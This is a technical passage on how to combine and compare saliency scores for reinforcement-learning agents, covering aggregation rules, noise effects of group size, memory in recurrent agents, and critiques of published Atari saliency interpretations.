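These rules can rank the same groups differently. Suppose group A has one input with a score of 0.9 and nine with 0, group B has ten inputs at 0.3, and group C has a hundred inputs at 0.05.

| Group | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 10% |
| B | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 34% |
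| C | 5.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 56% |

The maximum ranks A above B, while the sum and the mean rank B above A. C has the highest sum because it has ten times as many inputs, although none of them matters much individually.

With gradient saliency, the sum, maximum and mean of the scores each measure the effect of a different kind of change. If the inputs change by small amounts $\delta_i$, the output changes by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the derivative for input $i$. If every input in the group can move up or down by as much as $\varepsilon$, the largest possible effect is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. If only one input can move, it is $\varepsilon$ times their maximum. The mean gives the average effect of moving one input picked at random. The sum therefore suits disturbances that affect a whole object, such as flicker, and the maximum suits a single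 faulty pixel or sensor.

### Colour channels and stacked frames

A single pixel often has several scores to combine, even before pixels are grouped into objects. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative among a pixel's three colour channels. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, instead took the square root of the sum of squares. Their agent had to pick up a key early in an episode to open a door much later, and the key stood out in the saliency map of the agent's value estimate.

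*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) warns that combining scores can change what a map means, because some rules keep the sign of a score and others discard it. For example, suppose an agent receives four stacked frames and detects movement at a pixel by subtracting its brightness in the oldest frame from its brightness in the newest. The derivatives, from oldest frame to newest, are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Their signed sum is 0, which is the correct effect of brightening the pixel equally in all four frames. But the agent does use this pixel, as both the largest absolute derivative (1) and the sum of absolute derivatives (2) indicate.

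*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) found no consensus on how to combine channels, so it tried ten ways and reported the best result for each saliency method and measure of accuracy. Its test images come with questions, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, so the relevant object is known. Researchers rarely know what an agent's map should highlight, and choosing the rule that gives the most sensible-looking map would build their expectations into the result.

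### The attention profile

Atrey and colleagues define an object's saliency as the mean score within a box around its centre, so it depends on how tightly the box fits. If the surroundings score zero, doubling the box's width and height cuts the mean to a quarter but leaves the sum and the maximum unchanged.

Beylier and colleagues sum over the object's own pixels. Their hierarchical attention profile starts at the network's last hidden layer, which has 512 units in their Atari agents. LRP first gives each hidden unit $k$ a relevance $R_k^{(\text{output})}$ for the network's output. They keep the smallest set $S$ of units that accounts for at least 90% of the total, which saves computation and reduces noise. For each of these units, they run LRP again from the unit back to the pixels, starting with a relevance of 1, and add up what reaches the pixels $P_{o_j}$ of object $o_j$:

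$$R_j^{(k)}(x) = \sum_{p \in P_{o_j}} R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

The profile weights these sums by the units' own relevance and averages over the probe set $X$:

$$h(o_j) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k^{(\text{output})}(x)\; R_j^{(k)}(x)$$

For example, suppose two hidden units have relevances of 3 and 1. The first passes 50% of its relevance to the ball and 20% to the paddle, and the second passes 60% to the paddle and none to the ball. In this state, the ball scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the paddle scores 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.2. For other saliency methods, Beylier and colleagues use a simpler profile. They take absolute values, normalise each map, sum over the object's pixels and average over the probe set.

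For the Atari games, they use the variant of LRP that passes relevance back only along positive contributions, so scores within an object cannot cancel. For the simulated arm, whose inputs can be negative, they use a variant that also passes back negative relevance. An object's sum can then be small even when its individual scores are large, because scores of opposite sign cancel.

The labelling also requires every state in the probe set to contain all the objects under study, with no overlap between them. Avoiding overlap keeps each object's sum separate, but requiring every object to be present limits the Ms. Pac-Man probe set to moments when a fruit is on the screen.

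Summing makes most sense for methods whose scores add up to the output. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that if groups do not overlap and together cover every input, their sums add up to the same total as the individual scores. Inputs outside the named groups need a residual group, which in an Atari frame is the background. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) considered the maximum for brain data, where only a few neurons might carry the relevant information, but chose the sum, partly because outliers in noisy recordings would distort a maximum.

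### What a share leaves out

An object's share of the saliency can change a great deal depending on whether the total includes the background. In Beylier and colleagues' custom Pong games, gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and perturbation saliency each put more than 60% of the total on the background. If the background has 60%, an object with half of the remaining saliency has only 20% of the total. LRP put more on the objects, which Beylier and colleagues count in its favour. This assumes that the agent makes little use of the background, which a saliency study might be trying to find out. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) measures how much an image classifier depends on context by taking the ratio of relevance outside the box around a photograph's main object to relevance inside it.

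Shares also have to add up to 100%, so one group's share can fall when nothing about that group has changed. If the ball has a summed saliency of 2 and the paddle and bricks have 1 each, the ball's share is 50%. If the bricks then rise to 4, the ball's share drops to 29%, although the agent is as sensitive to the ball as before. Plotting the sums next to the shares shows which group's saliency changed.

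Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, used shares of importance to work out which sensors a four-legged robot needs. In simulation, they trained agents to trot, bound and recover their balance using nine kinds of readings, 64 inputs in total. They computed integrated gradients at every step, then divided each kind's importance over the whole motion by the total for all nine. Four kinds accounted for about 80%: joint positions, the gravity vector (which shows how the body is tilted), and the body's linear and angular velocity.

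Group size does not explain this result. The robot has twelve joints, and each of the other three readings consists of three numbers, so the four kinds make up 21 of the 64 inputs. They would have received 33% of the total importance if all inputs had been equally important, or 44% if all nine kinds had been. Agents that Yu and colleagues trained on only these four kinds performed about as well as those with all nine, and leaving out key readings significantly reduced performance or the success rate.

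### How the maximum grows with group size

None of these agent studies reports the maximum score over an object, but anyone who looks for the brightest spot on a heatmap is estimating a maximum by eye. We can derive how the maximum behaves under pure noise from basic probability, without experiments on agents.

Suppose the scores carry no information, and each is the absolute value of an independent Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. A single score stays below $m$ with probability $2\Phi(m/s) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Because the scores are independent, the probability that all $n$ stay below $m$ is

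$$P(\text{maximum} < m) = \big(2\Phi(m/s) - 1\big)^n$$

Setting this to one half gives the median of the maximum:

$$m_n = s\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1 + 2^{-1/n}}{2}\right)$$

A simpler approximation for the maximum is $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$. For large $m$, the chance that one score exceeds $m$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-m^2/2s^2}$. The maximum usually lies near the level that about one of the $n$ scores exceeds, so we set $n\,e^{-m^2/2s^2} = 1$ and solve for $m$. The approximation matches the maximum's slow growth with $n$ but is 17% too high for 10 inputs and 10% too high for 1,000.

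The table also includes two distributions in which extreme scores are more common. In one, the chance of exceeding $m$ is $e^{-m/s}$, and in the other it is $(s/m)^3$ for $m$ above $s$. Since $s$ means something different in each distribution, the columns can be compared only by how much their values grow.

| Inputs | Gaussian, median maximum | $s\sqrt{2\ln n}$ | Exponential tail | Cubic tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
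| 1 | 0.67s | 0 | 0.69s | 1.26s |
| 10 | 1.83s | 2.15s | 2.70s | 2.46s |
| 100 | 2.70s | 3.03s | 4.98s | 5.25s |
| 1,000 | 3.39s | 3.72s | 7.27s | 11.30s |

Suppose that the ball covers 10 pixels and the bricks cover 1,000. With Gaussian noise, the bricks' median maximum is 85% higher than the ball's. If the scores are independent and all follow the same continuous distribution, Gaussian or not, each of the 1,010 pixels is equally likely to have the highest score, so the bricks contain it with probability 1,000/1,010, or 99%.

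The same bias affects the pointing game, a common test for image classifiers. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) describes the test as one that a map passes if its most salient pixel lies inside a box around an object of the right class. A map of pure noise therefore passes with a probability equal to the fraction of the image that the boxes cover.

The sum depends even more on group size. The average absolute Gaussian score is 0.80s, so the expected sum rises from 8s for the ball to about 800s for the bricks, which gives the bricks a much larger share of the total. The expected mean is 0.80s for both, but the observed mean varies more in small groups, with a standard deviation of 0.19s for the ball and 0.02s for the bricks. If a researcher ranks many objects by their means, the small ones will tend to land at both the top and the bottom by chance.

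If the maximum is also taken over the steps of an episode, it covers many more scores and tends to be larger. For a 100-pixel object, the median maximum is 3.98s over 100 steps and 4.50s over 1,000, if scores at different steps are independent. As a Breakout agent improves, it keeps the ball in play for longer, so its peak saliency per episode could rise during training even if every score were noise. Taking the maximum over the same number of steps at every checkpoint avoids this.

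### Correlated scores and extreme pixels

Real saliency scores are usually correlated, which slows the growth of the maximum. With the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, for example, a 100-pixel object has only about four computed scores, and upsampling fills in the rest. The median maximum of four independent Gaussian scores is 1.41s, compared with 2.70s for a hundred. The blurred patches also overlap, so the effective number of independent scores is even lower. By Šidák's inequality, correlation between Gaussian scores with a given spread never makes them less likely to all stay below $m$, so the formula for independent scores gives an upper limit on the median maximum.

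Extreme scores have the opposite effect. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that a few pixels in gradient maps of photographs have much higher values than the average. The size of the effect depends on how quickly the probability of a score falls as scores get larger. When the group grows from 10 to 1,000 inputs, the median maximum grows by a factor of 1.9 with Gaussian scores, 2.7 with the exponential tail and 4.6 with the cubic tail.

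Outliers can also make the rest of a heatmap almost black, so *SmoothGrad* recommends capping scores at the 99th percentile. On an 80-by-80 frame, the cap gives the top 64 pixels the same score, so every object that contains one of them gets the same maximum. It is therefore better to compute group maxima before capping.

Dividing each frame's map by its own highest score also distorts curves over time, because a single extreme pixel in the background makes the ball's curve dip. Hung and colleagues instead scaled their maps by the 97th percentile over all pixels and all steps of the episode, so a given brightness represents the same score at every step.

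### Correcting for group size

For sums and shares, the simplest correction is to divide by area. An object that covers 1% of the screen and has 5% of the saliency has five times as much as an even spread would give it. This ratio equals the object's mean score divided by the mean over the whole screen. It fluctuates more for small objects because their mean is taken over fewer pixels.

Dividing a maximum by the number of inputs would overcorrect, because the maximum grows much more slowly than the number of inputs. Dividing by $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ would be right only for large groups of independent Gaussian scores. Measuring the effect of group size directly from the saliency map is safer. A researcher can move a copy of the object's outline to a few hundred random positions, take the maximum in each, and report how many of these maxima are lower than the real object's. With gradient saliency,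 this takes almost no extra computation because the map already exists.

The random groups should have the object's shape as well as its size. Scattered pixels are less correlated than adjacent ones, so their maximum tends to be higher, and comparing an object's maximum with theirs would understate how unusual the object is. Their mean fluctuates less, so comparing means would too often make an object seem exceptional when its saliency is only noise. Even with the right shape, most random groups in an Atari game fall on empty background, and an object may score higher than they do just because it is bright or has sharp edges.

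Comparing an object's score in the trained agent with its score in an untrained one avoids that difficulty, because the object's size, shape and brightness are the same in both. Beylier and colleagues rely on a similar principle when they compare the same objects across algorithms and games. An untrained network is a single random draw, so the baseline should include several. Training can also change the scale of the outputs, and therefore of every gradient, so shares or ranks are easier to compare than raw scores.

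A high quantile is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) suggests using the 90th percentile, or dividing by area, when brain regions differ greatly in size. For Gaussian noise, the 90th percentile of a large group is about 1.64s and doesn't grow as more inputs are added. However, it misses a strong signal that occupies less than a tenth of the group, which may be the signal the researcher is looking for. For example, five highly salient pixels in a hundred would leave the 90th percentile unchanged.

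CLEVR-XAI's rank accuracy also limits the effect of outliers. For an object of $K$ pixels, it is the fraction of the $K$ most salient pixels in the image that lie on the object, so an extreme pixel counts no more than any other in the top $K$. The expected score for noise is the fraction of the image that the object covers, which makes it easy to judge whether a score is high.

Researchers must choose how to divide the input into groups. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* notes that coarse grids favour diffuse signals, while fine grids can pick up localised ones but with more noise. In Breakout, a researcher could treat the wall as one group or each brick as a separate group. The wall's sum is the total of the bricks' sums, and its maximum is the largest of their maxima. If no score is negative, merging groups can therefore raise the sum and the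 maximum but never lower them.

### Small changes and the order of averaging

The maximum cannot move further than the scores themselves. Suppose a small disturbance changes every score by at most $d$, and let $M$ be the maximum before and $M'$ the maximum after. If input $k$ has the highest score afterwards, then

$$M' = s'_k \le s_k + d \le M + d$$

The same argument with before and after exchanged gives $M \le M' + d$, so $|M' - M| \le d$.

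The input with the highest score can still change. If the ball scores 0.50 and the opponent's paddle 0.49, a change of 0.01 in each can swap their scores. The maximum over the screen stays at 0.50, but the brightest spot moves from one object to the other. In a video of saliency maps, the agent's focus can therefore appear to jump between objects while the scores barely change.

The same bound applies to the mean, which usually moves much less because independent changes partly cancel. The sum can move by as much as $nd$. Shares have no comparable limit, because the total may be close to zero. For example, a group that scores 0.01 out of a total of 0.02 has a share of 50%, and adding 0.02 to its score raises the share to 75%. Totals this small can easily occur with gradients of a probability, which nearly vanish when the agent gives one action a probability close to 1.

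When researchers average over many steps, the order of operations also matters for the maximum. One option is to take the maximum at each of $T$ steps and then average. The other is to average each input's score over the steps and then take the maximum. The first result is never smaller. At every step, the maximum is at least as large as the score of any particular input $i$, so

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_j s_j(t) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_i(t)$$

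This holds for every input, including the one with the highest average.

The difference can be large for moving objects. Suppose the ball visits ten pixels in ten steps, and the pixel it occupies scores 1 while the others score 0. The average of the maxima is then 1 and the maximum of the averages is 0.1, so averaging first would make the ball nearly invisible. But averaging first also reduces noise. For 100 pixels of Gaussian noise, the average of the maxima settles at about 2.7s, while the maximum of the averages approaches 0.80s as the number of steps grows.

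Sums avoid the problem, because the order of adding over pixels and steps doesn't change the total. A group's share, however, depends on whether we average its shares at each step or calculate one share from the combined totals. Suppose a group has 9 of 10 units of saliency at one step and 0.1 of 1 unit at the next. Its average share is 50%, but its share of the combined total is 83%. Yu and colleagues use the combined total, so steps with high overall saliency count for more.

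### Redundant inputs

No rule for combining scores can correct errors already present in them. Suppose two inputs are always identical, like two sensors that measure the same angle. The table shows four networks that use these inputs in different ways. Both inputs are 1, masking sets an input to 0, and each score is the resulting fall in the output.

| Network's output | Masking the first | Masking the second | Sum | Maximum | Masking both |
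|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The larger of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The smaller of the two | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

As long as the sensors agree, the four networks give identical outputs. In the third network, each input compensates for a change in the other, so the sum, mean and maximum are all zero. In the fourth, the sum is too high because it counts the same effect twice. If a network averaged a hundred copies instead of two, the maximum would fall to 0.01, although the output would depend on the information just as much.

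Atari agents with stacked frames constantly receive near-copies of the same input. An unhit brick looks the same in all four frames, so masking it in only the newest frame leaves three copies. In the robots that Yu and colleagues studied, the joint angles determine the position of a foot relative to the body. Foot positions may have received a low share because the network already had the same information from the joints. The successful retraining shows that the robot can do without foot positions, but they could still be informative.

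Masking the whole group at once solves the problem when all the copies belong to it. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes the general approach of treating each group as a single input and removing it whole, and notes that removing a single pixel is unlikely to change a prediction meaningfully. The method misses copies in other groups. In Pong, for example, an agent can use the opponent's paddle in place of the ball. In a button-pressing task that Beylier and colleagues studied, the buttons never moved, so an agent could find them from its joint readings alone.

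Detecting such substitutes requires masking combinations of groups, which is practical when there are few groups. The ball, paddle, bricks and score of Breakout have only 16 combinations, counting the unmasked screen, and nine kinds of robot readings have 512. Both numbers are small enough to calculate exact Shapley values for the groups.

The drawback is a much larger change to the input, so the output is more likely to change just because the screen is unfamiliar. Larger groups disturb more of the screen, so group size matters here too. A suitable control is to cover an equally large area elsewhere, although in a game with a mostly black background, covering that area with black may change nothing.

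## Saliency within an episode

A saliency map covers a single step of play. To follow an input through an episode, a researcher computes its score at every step, which gives a series

$$s_i(t) = S(i,\, o_t,\, x_t,\, \theta,\, m), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

Within an episode, the weights $\theta$ and the method $m$ stay fixed while the state $x_t$ changes, and the output $o_t$ may change too. A saliency curve for the chosen action switches between the left and right logits when the agent changes direction, so it can jump even if neither logit has become more or less sensitive to the ball. Using the same output throughout, such as the value estimate or the difference between the right and left logits, avoids these jumps.

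### One scale for the whole episode

Saliency videos often scale each frame so that its highest score has full brightness. Suppose the ball scores 0.2 and the paddle 0.1 at one step, and they score 2.0 and 1.0 a few steps later. Both frames show the ball at full brightness and the paddle at half brightness, so viewers can't see the tenfold rise in saliency.

Hung and colleagues avoided this in their key-and-door task by scaling with the 97th percentile of scores over the whole episode. If $\hat g_t(p)$ is the slightly smoothed score of pixel $p$ at step $t$ and $g_{97}$ is that percentile, they showed the pixel with opacity

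$$\alpha_t(p) = \min\left(0.3 + 0.7\,\frac{\hat g_t(p)}{g_{97}},\; 1\right)$$

on a black background. A pixel with no saliency therefore still appears at 30% opacity, which keeps the scene recognisable, and the top 3% of scores all appear at 100%. The first two phases of the task last 525 steps, so this top 3% amounts to more than 15 whole frames' worth of pixels. If high saliency is confined to a few short moments, the cap can hide differences between them. A line graph needs no cap and can show the raw scores. The percentile also differs from one episode to another, so comparing the brightness of two episodes requires a common value of $g_{97}$.

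### How earlier frames affect the current action

An earlier frame can affect the current action through the frame stack or the network's memory. It can also affect it through the game, as when the agent sees the ball, moves the paddle, and then sees the paddle in its new position. Saliency scores miss this last effect because they measure what happens when one frame is changed and every other frame stays as recorded.

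To separate the frames by age, we can give the score a second index,

$$s_i(t, k) = \left|\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial x_{t-k,\,i}}\right|$$

where $k$ is how many steps ago the agent received the frame. The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues cover only $k = 0$. For an agent without memory that receives four stacked frames, $k$ runs from 0 to 3, and any older frame has a score of exactly zero. The ball occupies different pixels in each of the four frames, so a box around its current position can miss the older copies, which the agent needs to work out the ball's direction.

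In a recurrent network, a memory vector $h$ carries information from step to step. The derivative of the output at step $T$ with respect to the frame at an earlier step $t$ is a product with one factor for every step in between:

$$\frac{\partial o_T}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial o_T}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

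If the memory is a single number that follows $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, each factor is 0.9. An input's influence falls to 35% after 10 steps and to 0.5% after 50. The agents of Greydanus and colleagues have a more elaborate memory called an LSTM (long short-term memory), whose internal state $c$ changes by the rule

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde c_t$$

Here $\tilde c_t$ is new content, and the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) shows that how much saliency remains after many steps depends mainly on the forget gate $f_t$. With the gate at 0.9, the old content fades as in the simple example, but at 0.99, 61% of it remains after 50 steps.

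Fading saliency is accurate if the network no longer retains the input. Ismail and colleagues tested whether saliency also fades when the network does retain it. They made sequences of 100 steps with 100 readings per step. The readings were random noise, except for one block that they raised by 1 in one class and lowered by 1 in the other. When the block was in the first 30 steps, the LSTM classified only 53.4% of sequences correctly, close to chance, so a blank saliency map there could be accurate. When the block was in the middle, the LSTM classified 98.6% correctly, but the overlap between its saliency map and the block was still 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1.

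A network can depend completely on an old input and still have almost no gradient with respect to it. For example, suppose a memory follows $h_t = \tanh(5h_{t-1} + x_t)$, starts at 0, and receives 1 or −1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. It settles at almost exactly 1 or −1, so the first input determines the output at step 100. But once the memory has settled, each step multiplies the derivative by about 0.0009. Slightly changing the first input therefore has no noticeable effect, even though reversing its sign reverses the output. Replacing the old input and rerunning the network would reveal this dependence.

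Ismail and colleagues found similar evidence in brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. The rest period contained no usable information about which task they had performed, but when the data were ranked by saliency for the LSTM, more than 70% of the top tenth came from that period. Deleting that tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. They also built a modified network in which every step has direct access to earlier inputs. Deleting the data most salient for the modified network lowered the original LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM was using earlier data that its saliency map had missed. The modified network is a new network that has to be trained, so it cannot explain an existing agent.

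### Agents that remember too much

Gradients do not fade in every kind of memory. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, trained agents with seven kinds of memory on ten games, each of which has one version that shows everything the agent needs and another that hides part of it. They took the gradient of the Q-values at the end of a trajectory with respect to every frame $x_t$ before it, and calculated each frame's share:

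$$\delta(t) = \frac{\sum_a \lVert \partial Q_T(a)/\partial x_t \rVert_1}{\sum_{j}\sum_a \lVert \partial Q_T(a)/\partial x_j \rVert_1}$$

This is a group share in which each frame is a group.

In every fully visible game, and with every kind of memory, frames from the first two-thirds of the trajectory had a substantial share of the saliency. Even frames with an empty board received some. All of it should have fallen on the current frame, which is sufficient in these games. The networks could have ignored the past, because they also had a connection that bypassed the memory.

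Wang and colleagues then tested whether old frames affected later decisions. They added noise to one early frame of a recorded trajectory and found that the agent's preferred action could change much later. Because noise may also confuse the layers that process images, they separately shuffled the first few observations, which kept every frame familiar and changed only the order. The later Q-values also changed. This supports the gradient results, but the published examples of shuffling cover only three games and do not test whether frames with a larger share have a larger effect.

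Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, try to summarise such a profile in one number, the average distance to the observations that influence the agent:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T - t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

The weight $w_t$ is the average size of the derivatives of all later outputs with respect to the observation at step $t$. In one test, the agent has to repeat the observation from exactly $k$ steps ago, so the true range is known. Depending on the type of memory, the measured range was between 8.4 and 12.3 steps for $k = 1$ and between 12.2 and 16.7 for $k = 10$. The measured range increases with $k$ but greatly overstates it when $k$ is small.

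Part of the excess arises because the formula counts distance back from the end of the window, even when an observation influenced an output much earlier in the window. An agent that perfectly copied the previous observation would therefore get a range of about 11 in a window of 50 steps.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also ran a behavioural test, which gave a much clearer result. At every step, they rebuilt the agent's memory from only the last $m$ observations. On the task with $k = 1$, performance peaked at $m = 2$ or $m = 4$ with every type of memory. Deleting old memories can improve performance. In a noisy pole-balancing task, large agents scored 0.47 out of 1 with their normal memory and 0.95 with a memory rebuilt from about the last 14 observations.

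Interrupting an agent's memory can also show when in an episode that memory matters. *MemJev* (2026) reports a test in which a robot policy watched a demonstration and then acted with its memory frozen, so it saw only the last few frames of its own actions. It did as well as the normal version for the first 12 seconds and then fell behind. From then on, it needed information that the normal version had stored since the demonstration.

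### What Greydanus and colleagues saw

Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three episodes of 2,000 frames and looked for changes that seemed to explain the agents' strategies. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the agent's own paddle was salient, but the ball and nearly everything else were not. After the shot, saliency moved entirely to the ball. This suggested a different strategy from the one they had inferred from ordinary video, which was to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim at the top.

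Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent are fully predictable. The second half of the pattern would be expected even without such a routine, since neither paddle can change the outcome after the shot. The first half could also be due to the agent's memory, which may already hold the ball's path from earlier frames, so that the current frame adds little. Blurring the ball in all of the last 20 frames at once would help show whether the agent is following a memorised routine or relying on its memory of the ball.

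In Breakout, strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounces above the bricks and scores quickly. The agent seemed to enter a "tunnelling mode" within a single frame, whereas Greydanus and colleagues had expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. In their example, the value map showed relatively little saliency at first. Twenty frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and continued to do so for the next 70 frames. In Space Invaders, an alien became salient first in the policy map and then in the value map, shortly before the agent shot it.

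To test when memory matters, Greydanus and colleagues also shrank the LSTM's memory vector by 1% at each step and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, while the pattern in Space Invaders was less clear. This fits the idea that the agent uses memory to time its final movement, but they call the result preliminary and note that the policy may be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Shrinking the network's encoding of the current frame by 1% as well would provide a comparison. If both effects rise by the same factor before contact, the policy has become more sensitive in general and memory has no special role. Even a clear peak for memory would not identify which earlier frames matter, because the test shrinks the entire vector.

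### When a curve moves with an event

All these interpretations rely on saliency changing when something happens in the game. Suppose the left side of the wall becomes salient whenever a tunnel opens there. The agent may have recognised the tunnel, or it may be responding to the location itself, or to the many missing bricks and high displayed score that tend to accompany a tunnel. If these always occur together, watching more episodes won't show which one raised the saliency. To find out whether it was the tunnel, the researcher has to change the tunnel and leave the rest alone.

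Such tests were rare among the 46 published claims that Atrey and colleagues collected. In all 46, researchers took salient regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims had further experiments. One added saliency samples from more runs of the game, and the other two changed the game, for instance by placing an extra pellet next to a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual path. The agent ignored the pellet, which suggested that it had memorised the route. None of the eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues, including those about the kill shot and tunnelling, had a separate test. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Several years later, Beylier and colleagues still describe the usual practice as inspecting one agent's maps by eye in a few states.

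Atrey and colleagues tested three of their own claims with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers directly set the score and the positions of objects. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar and used gradient, blur and object saliency.

If a Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should stay salient when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The saliency pattern still did not follow the tunnel. Mirroring the whole scene did not mirror the saliency map either. The tunnel's saliency evidently depended on its location, which counts against the agent having a general concept of tunnels. However, an agent that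 always digs in the same place could still have learned to aim there.

**The Amidar score.** The high saliency of the score display suggested that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. The table lists the four ways in which Atrey and colleagues altered the display:

| Manipulation | What the display showed | Correlation (object saliency) |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
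| Random | a new number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed | one number from 0 to 200 throughout | 0.041 |
| Decremented | 3,000, falling by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 |

They averaged 50 samples of each over the first 1,000 steps. The drop in reward usually came from agents dying sooner. The last column shows the step-to-step correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency. It was between 0.26 and 0.29 for gradient saliency, where reported, and between −0.10 and −0.02 for blur saliency.

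The study's main text calls all but one of the object-saliency correlations insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values match what would be expected from 1,000 independent measurements, and neighbouring steps of a game are far from independent. If each curve had a correlation of 0.95 with itself one step later, the 1,000 steps would be equivalent to only about 51 independent ones, and a correlation would need to reach about 0.28 to be significant. Atrey and colleagues also set saliency to zero after an agent died and carried its last reward forward, which could create a correlation on its own. The figures are therefore too weak to establish a relationship in either direction.

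Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, since similar saliency curves occurred with different rewards. That is right, but the experiment also supports part of the original claim, because the agents did depend on the display. An agent that reads the display should keep reading it when the number is wrong, so the display's saliency should stay high.

In Amidar, enemies near the player looked more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for danger. Atrey and colleagues recorded the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured again. The blur saliency results show why the second measurement is necessary. A negative correlation means that closer enemies are more salient.

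| Enemy | Correlation with distance, watching only | After moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

In ordinary play, all five correlations with distance had the expected sign. When the researchers set the distance, only enemy 1's correlation remained significant, and it was weak. Something else that varied with distance probably accounts for much of the original pattern. The other four enemies were salient less often, so their samples were smaller and a weak effect could have gone undetected. With object saliency, the correlations in ordinary play were clear for only two enemies, with opposite signs, and none was significant after the enemies were moved. Gradient saliency showed weak negative correlations in ordinary play and none after the enemies were moved.

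### Is the map wrong or the reader?

Huber, Limmer and André, in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that a failed hypothesis does not show whether the map misrepresents the network or a person drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate map. They also note that Atrey and colleagues relied on people both to form and to check the hypotheses. Huber and colleagues prefer automatic tests of whether a map reflects the network, such as uncovering the most salient pixels first. These tests do not rely on a human reader, but they cannot assess a claim about aiming or danger, because such a claim goes beyond what any map contains.

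The objection applies to the three experiments to different degrees. In the score experiment, the map was accurate about the display, but it would be a mistake to expect its curve to track reward. In the enemy experiment, blur saliency was higher for nearby enemies during normal play, so an observer who noticed this pattern misjudged only its cause.

The tunnel experiment is harder to judge because it assumes that a trained agent's representation keeps the same relationship with saliency when the scene changes. Atrey and colleagues argue that this should hold because the representation is fixed. But moving the bricks also changes how certain the agent is and how much reward it expects, and either can alter the saliency scores even though the weights are fixed. The agent might therefore still be aiming for the tunnel even if the tunnel's saliency falls.

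Recording the agent's actions as well as its saliency would resolve this question. If the agent sends the ball towards the moved tunnel while the map stays dark there, the map is incomplete. If it keeps aiming at the old location, the change in the map is accurate and the agent has not learned a general tunnelling strategy. Atrey and colleagues report only saliency for the tunnel. Their agents also had no memory, unlike those of Greydanus and colleagues, so their results do not directly refute the earlier observations. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes to the game would work poorly on agents with memory, because the effects of one change can carry over into the next. Restoring both the game and the agent's memory vector from a saved copy before each change would prevent this.

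## Saliency across training

To follow saliency through training, a researcher saves checkpoints $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, scores each of them on a collection of states $X$, and plots the average score of every input group against training time. For group $G$, the curve is

$$A_G(k) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} s_G(x, \theta_k)$$

where $s_G$ is the group's sum, mean, maximum or share.

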